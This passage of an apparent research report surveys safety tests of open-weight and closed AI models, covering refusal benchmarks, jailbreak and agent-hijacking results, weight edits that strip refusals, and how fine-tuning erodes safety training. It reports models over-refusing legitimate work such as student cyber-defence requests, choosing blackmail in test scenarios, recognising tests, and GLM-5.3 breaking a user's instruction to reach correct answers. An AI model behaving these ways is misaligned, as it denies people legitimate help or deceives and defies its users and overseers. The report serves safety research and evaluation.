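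For larger models, the best evidence comes from *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026), by a team led by Fudan University in Shanghai. The team tested those four models and Grok 4.1 Fast, of which only Alibaba's Qwen3-VL has downloadable weights. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, and on BBQ, a test for social bias. The last column covers 100 harmful requests that the researchers disguised with 30 published jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals.

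| Model | Developer | SORRY-Bench | BBQ | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 92.27 | 98.00 | 54.26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 87.95 | 99.00 | 41.17 |
| Doubao 1.8 | ByteDance | 90.45 | 71.00 | 31.43 |
| Qwen3-VL | Alibaba | 92.27 | 45.00 | 33.42 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 60.68 | 70.00 | 46.39 |

Qwen3-VL tied with GPT-5.2 on blunt requests, and a closed American model came last by a wide margin. These results don't easily fit a simple ranking of developers by country or by whether they publish their weights. The two leaders also tied at 96.67% on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, but that tie is weaker evidence than it looks because the sample seems to have been smaller than reported. The report says it used 331 questions, but Doubao's score of exactly 75.00% is impossible with that many. All five scores would fit a sample of 60.

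Qwen3-VL may have done so badly on BBQ partly because the researchers used another Qwen model to remove the easy questions, which probably left ones that are especially hard for Qwen models. The results on harmful requests may instead be biased in Qwen3-VL's favor, since the classifier that judged the answers was Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

Jailbreaks reduced every model's score, and the gap between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL grew from nothing to 21 points. GPT-5.2 withstood all 30 jailbreaks on only 6 of the 100 requests, and Qwen3-VL did so on none. Followers have therefore caught up with the leader on requests without jailbreaks, but even the leader isn't reliable against jailbreaks. Ma and colleagues' main results don't cover refusals of harmless requests, so a high score might partly reflect excessive caution.

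### Images and robots

Refusals have spread much less to open models that produce images. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, tested two commercial systems and 13 open models that handle both text and images, though not every model could do every task. They wrote prompts around harmful goals but wrapped them in plausible contexts, so that crude filters would not catch them. Three judge models then assessed the results, and their average ratings matched human ratings closely. The table shows how often some of the systems produced harmful content from a text prompt:

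| Model | Harmful text | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.2% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 36.4% | 44.0% |
| Janus-Pro (open, DeepSeek) | 50.3% | 64.1% |
| BAGEL (open, ByteDance) | 54.5% | 66.8% |
| Show-o (open) | 15.5% | 60.6% |

Lee and colleagues report that the open models they tested showed no sign of working safety filters, since they neither refused unsafe requests nor returned error messages. The researchers detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot" in the first 20 characters of an answer. This could miss a refusal that began with an explanation, although they say they checked manually and found that the phrases covered every refusal.

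Whenever GPT-5 or Gemini blocked a request for an image, the block came from a system-level safeguard and never from a refusal written by the model. A developer that copied only the models' training would therefore not get these blocks.

Some open models may look safe only because they are not very capable. Show-o gave few harmful text answers, but its more capable successor, Show-o2, gave them 54.1% of the time. In tasks such as combining two images, open models produced harmful results less often than commercial ones, in 27.6% of cases compared with 39.2%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the open models often failed to understand the instructions. Improving the models' abilities without any safety work could make them more dangerous in these tasks.

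The hospital-robot study shows that refusals in conversation may not carry over to actions. The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 closed models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. All 17 models in the Llama family exceeded 60%, although Meta's small models were among the most cautious in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit. Asking for a plan in a rigid computer format instead of a prose reply may weaken refusals. Models were more likely to carry out harmful orders that sounded routine, such as ignoring an alarm, than orders to steal supplies or smash equipment.

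Age explains part of the gap between closed and open models, but some closed models also have high violation rates. OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, had a rate of 93.3%. The study is also limited because OpenAI's models both wrote the orders and judged the responses, and the researchers checked only 45 judgements by hand. They also turned off extended reasoning wherever they could, which may have put newer models at a disadvantage.

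Nakao and Takemoto tried Self-Reminder, a published method that adds text telling the model to be responsible, on the 17 models with violation rates above 80%. The average rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the added text, one of Google's small medical models refused 96.3% of harmless orders, up from 7%. Mistral's optional system prompt worked on the same principle, so its perfect score in the company's own test may poorly predict how such prompts perform elsewhere.

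### Refusing people with good reasons

Over-refusal can hurt the people that safety training should protect. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless ToxiGen prompts that mentioned Jewish people. When a user wrote that they were proud of their Jewish heritage, Llama-3-8B replied that it couldn't provide anything that might seem discriminatory.

In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which American students defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were therefore legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

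The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They most often refused requests to make a system more secure (43.8%), and they refused no requests to analyse logs. Saying that the work was authorised seemed to increase refusals, perhaps because attackers often claim the same thing. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, and the rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed those mentions.

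The true refusal rates are probably lower, because Campbell and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, this method found refusals in 50%, while human reviewers found them in 35%. The models were from 2024. The paper treats the 2,390 prompts as 2,390 conversations in total, so the three models evidently did not all answer the same prompts, and differences between the students' questions could explain some of the gap between Claude and Llama.

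A student who gets a refusal from Claude can ask an open-weight model instead, and so can an attacker. The refusal then does little to stop the attack but slows the defender down. This casts some doubt on the view that the most careful developer always prevents the most harm.

### Which behaviours have spread

Refusing openly harmful requests, or answering them harmlessly, is the safety behavior that has spread furthest. Small open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba do this well, and Alibaba's rarely refuse harmless requests. DeepSeek's distilled models, some models for particular languages and, on Ma and colleagues' evidence, Grok do it less well. None of these studies covers Z.AI's GLM or Moonshot's Kimi, which government institutes have tested.

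Resistance to jailbreaks hasn't spread much because even the leading developers have not achieved it. Safe behaviour in images and robot plans is found mostly in commercial systems, and is inconsistent even there. Published refusal examples are mainly text conversations, so developers who copy them have fewer examples for images and robot plans, though the audits don't establish whether this causes the gap.

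Refusals are also probably less well calibrated than the benchmarks suggest. Developers can see the public benchmarks and train on similar prompts, and most benchmark questions don't come from people with a real task to finish. Llama-3.3-70B refused 0.26% of the harmless prompts on OR-Bench, but 6.6% of the students' requests. If the phrase search overcounted Llama's refusals as much as it did refusals in the checked sample, the rate for the students' requests would be about 4.6%, still nearly 18 times the OR-Bench rate. The gap would be smaller for most users because cybersecurity is an unusually difficult subject for refusals, but a mistaken refusal in cybersecurity work can help an attacker.

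## Tests by government institutes and non-profits

Government institutes and non-profits have tested large open-weight models from Z.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek, often as agents that use tools and work through a task in many steps. Most of the government tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

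### DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

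CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads, such as an email or a website. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow these instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details.

These are large gaps, and CAISI used the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. But NIST's announcement doesn't specify where the testers ran DeepSeek's models or whether the American ones had filters around them. It also gives one combined figure for the four American models. One of them, gpt-oss, has downloadable weights, so a separate result for it would have helped show how much of the gap came from training and how much from hosting. The announcement also had a political purpose, since the Commerce Secretary used it to argue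 that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Two months later it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, but reported only the model's abilities and political censorship, not whether it refused harmful requests or resisted hijacking. The model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. This gap may come from training the model to satisfy China's rules for public chatbots, or from pretraining, because Chinese-language text probably repeats those talking points more often.

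### Stated malice and ordinary-looking tasks

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, when it was probably the most capable open-weight model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers without adding filters.

The testers first sent GLM-5.2 a set of 30 single-message cyber requests with clearly malicious or unauthorised purposes, on subjects such as sabotage and getting past security software. It refused most of them. The testers then tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the one that worked best against each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and its answers often contained less relevant detail than without the jailbreak.

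The testers also gave GLM-5.2 10 tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task supplies a copy of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, with a known flaw and the patch that fixes it. The model has up to 300 turns to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and make it as powerful as it can. GLM-5.2 never refused a task.

The two results are compatible because the 30 requests were openly malicious and the exploit tasks were not. CAISI chose that wording deliberately, since much cyber work is legitimate and a refusal is only clearly right when the intent is bad. The exploit tasks resembled work that security researchers do every day. In a hypothetical case, a model might refuse "help me break into my employer's payroll system" and accept "show that the flaw in this payroll software is exploitable", although both answers could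 contain the same code. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to respond more to a request's stated purpose than to the help it gives. OpenAI's o3 had a similar weakness when it judged requests about a firework compound by how they sounded.

With only 10 tasks in the test, a model that refuses a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of the 10 about 6% of the time. However, other testers found the same pattern.

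UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Moonshot's next large model. The institutes first published their results four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, and the hosting arrangements allowed only a small set of cyber tests. The institutes asked Kimi K3 to build exploits and to attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either task. It completed the attack in one of 10 attempts, though the network had no defenders and its designers had deliberately left a way through. The institutes reported no results for openly malicious requests.

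SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber tests on it. The article doesn't say how SaferAI hosted GLM-5.2 or how many tasks it used. The security company Irregular later tested the next version, GLM-5.3, on 13 simulated cyber operations. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that GLM-5.3 also refused nothing and completed three of the operations at least once.

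Developers differed less on biology than on cyber tasks, but in the same direction. When CAISI asked sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered fewer than the other Chinese models, but many more than the American models and in more detail. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, which may again reflect wording, since CAISI chose sensitive questions and SaferAI chose tasks with legitimate uses. CAISI's graders scored only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, so some answers may have been wrong.

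People disagree about whether a model should refuse exploit tasks at all. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a break-in by OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. The American students whose requests Campbell and colleagues analysed would have liked fewer refusals. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

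Even if Delangue is right, refusals that depend on stated intent are unlikely to prevent much harm. They stop people who admit what they are doing, but an attacker can get the same treatment as a security researcher by not mentioning the motive, which takes no technical skill.

### People who keep trying

Other attackers state their purpose and then try to get around the refusal. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They sent prompts to the version DeepSeek hosts, through its official API. The model blocked every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

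They then tried three kinds of attack, which succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every category. The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours to prepare, and none required expertise in machine learning. The quickest was a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on the new one without changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so attackers would have received competent answers.

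In the harm-avoided calculation, $e$ for a model like this one is roughly the share of harm that comes from people who ask bluntly and give up after a refusal. If they send 90% of the harmful requests but would cause only half of the harm, the safeguard stops 90% of the requests but only 50% of the harm. Nobody knows the real proportions, but the FAR.AI results suggest that these proportions matter more than the refusal rate on direct requests, which was already 100%.

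Tests that use weaker attacks can give the opposite impression. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a small self-published study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.032 on StrongREJECT, where lower is safer, compared with 0.203 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.053 for GPT-4o. Agarwal used a fixed set of prompts, whereas FAR.AI's researchers looked for attacks that worked against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in particular. A low score on a fixed set is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist people who keep trying.

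The American companies have the same problem, though perhaps to a lesser degree. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can repair those models because they host them, but DeepSeek can't repair downloaded copies of V4-Pro.

GLM-5.3 is a useful test of whether extra precautions by a follower developer make a difference. Z.AI said that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic tested the model after its release. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same attacks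 failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They describe GLM-5.3 as lacking meaningful safeguards.

Yet Z.AI's unmodified model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Z.AI had matched leading developers in refusing direct requests but had not made those refusals hard to bypass.

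Anthropic competes with Z.AI and keeps its own weights private, so it benefits if people see open models as dangerous. Its comparison also partly reflects who has access to the weights. One of its methods edits the weights to remove refusals, which cut the refusal rate to 6% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for its smaller Flash version. Nobody outside Anthropic can do this to Claude. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of Z.AI's training, but a fair measure of what an attacker can do with each company's model.

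The weakness matters more as the models improve. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

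### Filters on one side of the comparison

When CAISI compared the safeguards of GLM-5.2 with those of American models, it left the American companies' system-level safeguards on because the public gets the models that way. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without such safeguards, as they would run if someone downloaded them and added nothing. This comparison makes sense for CAISI's purposes because an attacker faces the same difference.

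The difference makes it hard to tell whether Z.AI has trained its model as well as OpenAI has. In a hypothetical example, if trained-in refusals stopped 60% of harmful requests at both companies and OpenAI's filter caught three-quarters of the rest, OpenAI's model would stop 90% and Z.AI's 60%. The 30-percentage-point gap would come entirely from the filter, even though the training was equally good.

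CAISI's own capability tests give some indication of how much the filters do. CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for these tests but left their trained-in refusals in place. Opus 4.8 earned 38% of the available points on the full set of 41 ExploitBench tasks, and GPT-5.5 earned 41%. UK AISI and CAISI used the same arrangement in the Kimi K3 tests, where the most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack.

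Training evidently doesn't stop American models from doing a lot of exploit work either. The institutes did not report how often the models refused in these runs, so a few refusals could have lowered the scores. Still, the American developers' advantage on this kind of task seems to come largely from the filters. Lee and colleagues found something similar with images, where system-level safeguards accounted for every block by the commercial models. A developer that copied a leading developer's refusal training perfectly might still release an open-weight model that builds exploits when asked.

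The hosting arrangements differ enough between tests that the percentages are hard to compare:

| Test | Where the open-weight model ran | System-level safeguards on the models compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, DeepSeek R1-0528 | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, safeguards and hijacking | CAISI's servers, no filter | On for American models |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, capability | CAISI's servers, no filter | Off for American models |
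| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | Not stated; hosting limited the tests | Off for American models |
| Struppek and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek's official API | No comparison model |
| Agarwal, Kimi K3 | Moonshot's service with its filter, and a third-party host without one | Whatever each provider normally applies |

Agarwal's audit shows how much a single model's results can depend on who hosts it. He sent XSTest's harmless and harmful prompts to Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service and through Together, a company that ran the official weights without a filter.

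| Kimi K3 on XSTest | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service | 70% | 98% |
| Weights run by Together | 4% | 86.5% |

Kimi K3 appears far too cautious when tested through Moonshot's service. When run from its open weights on Together, it rejects far fewer harmless requests but also answers more harmful ones. Moonshot's service returned empty answers to most of the harmless prompts, evidently because its filter blocked them before the model could reply. Agarwal also turned off the model's extended reasoning on Together but not on Moonshot's service, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. The audit's appendix lists other XSTest figures that don't match these, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

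The same thing happens with closed models. In Agarwal's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 26.4% of 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions right because a filter blocked 757 of them. It scored 65.1% on the questions that got through. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access for "prohibitive biological use" after he ran these questions through its models. This was a mistake in his case, since he was doing safety research.

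FAR.AI's result suggests, however, that a hosted service is not necessarily better protected than the weights. Struppek and colleagues ran their attacks through DeepSeek's own API, where any filters the company applies were presumably active, and the attacks still worked almost every time. How well a hosted service is protected depends on whether the developer has built good filters and keeps them up to date.

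### Hijacked agents and ignored instructions

GLM-5.2 resisted agent hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models had the year before. CAISI tested it in a simulated office and hid attacks in made-up emails, calendar events and documents. The testers started from 31 public hijacking attacks and combined four malicious tasks with three places to hide the instructions. For each of the 12 combinations, they used a separate set of trials to pick the attack that worked best on the model being tested. None of the attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

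Public attacks are a limited test because a developer may have trained on them. CAISI had argued that hijacking tests need to adapt, since new attacks can succeed against systems that resist known ones. It therefore also ran an automated search for attacks tailored to each model, five times for one malicious task with the instructions hidden in one location. GLM-5.2 resisted the attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. The American models had their system-level safeguards on, so, as with refusals, those safeguards may explain some of the difference.

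The improvement over DeepSeek is hard to interpret because the two evaluations tested different developers' models ten months apart, and CAISI doesn't say how Z.AI made GLM-5.2 resistant. Z.AI may have used published methods or its own, or the model may simply have become better at telling its user's instructions from other text.

Resistance to hijacking still looks promising for the argument that publishing safety techniques reduces harm, because it protects the person who runs the model. A company whose agent reads customer emails has no reason to make it easier to hijack, whereas someone who wants help with fraud does have a reason to remove a refusal. In the harm-avoided calculation, $s$, the share of use in which the safeguard is still in place, could therefore stay high even after people download the weights. The main threat would be further training that accidentally damages the safeguard.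 A less careful developer also has more reason to adopt such a technique, because its own customers would otherwise suffer.

GLM-5.3 followed its own user's instructions less reliably. When Irregular asked it to find flaws in open-source code, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. The instructions did not forbid this. In a separate test, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. Pogorelec (2026) also reported these violations in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

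Irregular warned, according to Qazinform, that rewarding such answers during training could reinforce the habit. This matters for followers that use reinforcement learning with programs that check answers, as several do for mathematics and code, because these programs reward a correct result whether or not the model respected the user's conditions. Refusal training wouldn't fix this, because the request is harmless and the model is right to answer it.

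### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it recognises that someone is testing it, in which case the results overstate how safe it is in ordinary use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Neo Research, an AI safety laboratory in Singapore, adapted a test from Anthropic that puts models in fictional situations where something seems to threaten their goals or continued operation. MEXC's *Can AI Safety Tests Be Trusted After Kimi Scores 60% Awareness?* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post's reporting, gives these awareness scores:

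| Model | Developer | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | Z.AI | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 17% |

If awareness of being tested makes models look safer than they are, it probably does so at least as much for Claude as for the Chinese models. Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning rather than better alignment, so a low score isn't necessarily a good sign.

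Agarwal found even higher awareness in Kimi K3. He read 100 transcripts himself and judged that the model said it was in a test in every one. In 42 it quoted the test's name, "agentic misalignment", and in 53 it named Anthropic, which published the test. Kimi K3's training data presumably included descriptions of the test. Publishing a safety test lets other developers use it, but can also make the test less informative about the models they train later.

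Recognising a test does not reliably make a model behave well. Agarwal's version gave models an opportunity to blackmail someone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned being in a test 61% of the time and never chose blackmail, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro mentioned it 1% of the time and chose blackmail in 98% of runs. But GPT-4o never mentioned a test and chose blackmail in only 13% of runs. Kimi K3, run from its weights without Moonshot's filter, recognised the test 91% of the time and still chose blackmail in 22% to 26% of runs, depending on how Agarwal scored them.

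Awareness of being tested probably matters less for openly malicious requests than for these scenarios. A real criminal's blunt request closely resembles a benchmark question, so a model that refuses one will tend to refuse the other. Awareness could matter more for the exploit tasks, but in the opposite direction, because a model that recognises a public benchmark may conclude that its exploit will harm nobody and agree to build it. GLM-5.2 might therefore have refused some of the same work on a real company's systems, though an attacker could avoid such refusals by copying the benchmark's wording.

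## Experiments on adding safety training and on how long it lasts

In a controlled experiment, researchers start from one model, add or remove one ingredient, and test it again. This can isolate what a safety technique contributes, whereas audits and institute tests can't because they compare developers whose models differ in data, size and hosting at once. Controlled experiments therefore give better evidence on two quantities in the harm-avoided calculation: $e$, the share of harm that a safeguard prevents where it is running, and $s$, the share of use in which it is still in place. Most of these experiments use small models and automated judges, so the size of an effect is less certain than its direction.

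### What a small developer gets from refusal training

*Safety for Whom?* describes an experiment that a small company could afford. It used a single graphics processor, no human labellers, and Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The researchers instructed the model to refuse about 40,000 requests for political manipulation or propaganda, and a second model checked that each answer was a refusal. In a version with one attempt per prompt, about 20% of the prompts failed this check. Discarding those might have removed the hardest examples, so the researchers retried with firmer instructions until only 79 failures remained. They then trained the model on its own refusals.

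| | Before training | After training on refusals alone |
|---|---|---|
| Political manipulation requests refused | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Unsafe answers, average of three general benchmarks | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 2% | 74% |

The training prompts were all political, yet unsafe answers almost disappeared on benchmarks that cover many kinds of harm. Much of this drop happened because the model had learned to refuse anything that sounded sensitive. It refused 185 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, up from 5 (last row). A developer that measured only harmful answers would have picked this model as its best.

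Adding harmless prompts with helpful answers reduces over-refusal, and the source of those answers matters. In a version with fewer refusal examples, answers from an existing public dataset left over-refusal at 15.2%. Replacing them with Qwen3-8B's own answers, checked by the second model, lowered it to 5.2%. Adding harmless counterparts to the political requests cut mistaken refusals of similar prompts from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful counterparts fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%.

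However, adding harmless data also undid some of the safety gain. After a longer training run with public helpful answers mixed in, the model refused 13.2% of harmless XSTest prompts but gave unsafe answers to 18.5% of general harmful prompts. The safety improvement was only about 30% of what training on refusals alone had seemed to deliver.

The narrow topic is probably part of the problem. The researchers built on ThinkSafe, an earlier method that trains on many kinds of harmful request. In ThinkSafe's published results, the same model gave unsafe answers an average of 5.6% of the time across the three benchmarks and refused 1.2% of harmless prompts. The comparison is rough, because the researchers couldn't confirm that the two projects used identical prompts and settings. Still, it suggests that a small developer that copies the whole method and uses broad data can get most of the benefit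 without making the model refuse everything.

Results also vary by chance. Repeating some training runs with a different random starting point changed over-refusal on XSTest by up to 8 percentage points.

### The same recipe in Arabic

This problem is harder for developers working in other languages, because most published safety data is in English. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) machine-translated a public English collection of harmful prompts into Arabic and used it to train five models in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*. They tested the models on 12,077 prompts that people had written in Arabic, about a tenth of which were harmful.

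When trained on refusals alone, three of the models were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two within 30. Mixing in ordinary helpful examples fixed most of this problem. For four of the five models, the best mixture contained 95 helpful examples for every 5 refusals. The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused before and after training on its best mixture.

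| Model | Harmless, before | Harmless, after | Harmful, before | Harmful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4% | 16.5% | 86.2% | 92.3% |
| Fanar-1-9B | 28.8% | 14.0% | 74.7% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6% | 22.0% | 79.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5% | 22.6% | 71.1% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 18.6% | 69.9% | 92.4% |

ALLaM and Fanar, both built mainly for Arabic, improved on both measures. The other three models refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. On these test prompts, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 280 more harmful requests and about 1,100 more harmless ones, or roughly four added wrong refusals for each added correct one.

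No single setting worked for every model. A further round of direct preference optimisation made Qwen2.5-7B refuse fewer requests of every kind and Llama-3-8B refuse more. A developer that copies a published mixture without testing it on its own model may therefore get quite different results.

The safety training also transferred poorly to Arabizi, which is Arabic typed in Latin letters and digits. All five models refused fewer than 90% of harmful prompts in Arabizi, and three refused fewer than 55%. These figures are less reliable than the main ones because the judge model's labels matched human labels only 77.5% of the time on Arabizi. Models also didn't always give a harmful answer when they failed to refuse. Of the 44 harmful prompts in a hand-checked sample that got no proper refusal, 25 got harmful answers and the rest got confused, partial or safe replies.

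### Further training by businesses

Many companies that download a model train it further on their own data, such as customer-service conversations. *GradShield* (2026) summarises a large body of research in which even training on harmless data made models refuse less, although the measured drop in refusals depends heavily on the test used.

The amount of safety data in the original training makes a big difference. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, an anonymous conference submission, researchers trained copies of the pretrained Llama-2-7B on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus different numbers of safety examples. They then trained each copy again on one of two harmless datasets: Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, or SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. The table shows how often each copy gave harmful answers to harmful requests.

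| Safety examples in original training | Before further training | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.33% | 55.33% | 55.67% |
| 1,000 | 21.67% | 56.33% | 48.67% |
| 5,000 | 6.67% | 41.33% | 36.67% |
| About 7,700 | 3.33% | 32.33% | 29.67% |

Training on a thousand safety examples made the model look much safer at release, but after the Alpaca training it was no safer than the copy trained without any. The differences between 5,000 and 7,700 examples were small before the Alpaca training and larger after it. Testing a model only at release can therefore understate the benefit of more safety examples.

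Businesses can repair much of the damage with published safety data. When safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues made up 3% of the SAMSum training data, the model with the most original safety data gave harmful answers only 2.67% of the time. With Alpaca the figure was 21.67%, down from 32.33% without the safety examples but still far above the model's original rate. Even the copy with no earlier safety training improved, from 55.67% to 17.67% with SAMSum. Publishing safety data can therefore help the businesses that build on a model as well as its developer, provided the businesses know they need it.

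The researchers also found that safety training lasts longer when its examples are unlike the later training data, as measured by how the model represents them internally. In all eight comparisons with harmless later training, the dissimilar safety examples held up better than the similar ones, by 3 to 10.33 percentage points. Developers would find this hard to use because they don't know what their customers will train on. The finding is more useful to a company that fine-tunes models for clients, because it can see the client's data and choose a suitable starting model.

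They recommend keeping safety data private, since someone who knows what it contains could use that knowledge to undo the training. The evidence for this argument against publishing datasets is thin. In one of the comparisons where the later training was deliberately harmful, the model with dissimilar safety data did slightly worse than the one with similar data. Keeping Bianchi and colleagues' examples private would also have prevented honest businesses from using them to repair their models.

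### Caution in agents that use tools

Safety training for agents can last much longer. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky to carry out carelessly. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say by how much. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the amount.

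All 19 open-weight models in Plaut's experiment usually acted at the first opportunity, though Plaut had expected released models to start out safe and lose their caution through later training. The four models that Plaut went on to train scored between 1.39 and 1.74 for safety on a scale from 0 to 3. OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini scored 1.54, and GPT-5 scored 2.62. Developers' refusal training evidently hadn't taught these models to be careful with tools.

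Plaut therefore trained the four models for safety first and then for helpfulness, using direct preference optimisation both times. The measure of what lasted was

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{help}}}{S_{\text{safe}} - S_{\text{help}}}$$

where $S_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety score after safety training alone, $S_{\text{help}}$ the score after helpfulness training alone, and $S_{\text{both}}$ the score after one and then the other. If these were 2.4, 1.4 and 2.24, to take invented numbers, persistence would be 84%. That is also the average Plaut found, with individual models ranging from 64% to slightly over 100%.

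By the same measure, the Llama-2 model with 7,700 safety examples kept about 44% of its gain after training on Alpaca and 50% after training on SAMSum. With 1,000 examples, it kept none of its gain after Alpaca and about 21% after SAMSum.

The two experiments don't contradict each other, since they test different behaviour. Refusing a harmful request conflicts directly with training data in which the assistant always complies. Checking a dose before changing it can be part of doing the job well, and Plaut suggests that this overlap between safety and helpfulness may explain the result. But Plaut couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much. The experiment covered one benchmark and one training method, and none of the models was close to the state of the art.

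Across all of Plaut's training runs, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness. The training data included examples from models that were both safe and helpful, but none of the trained models learned to be both. A developer that competes on how much its agent gets done therefore has a reason to skip this training.

### Building a model into a scientific agent

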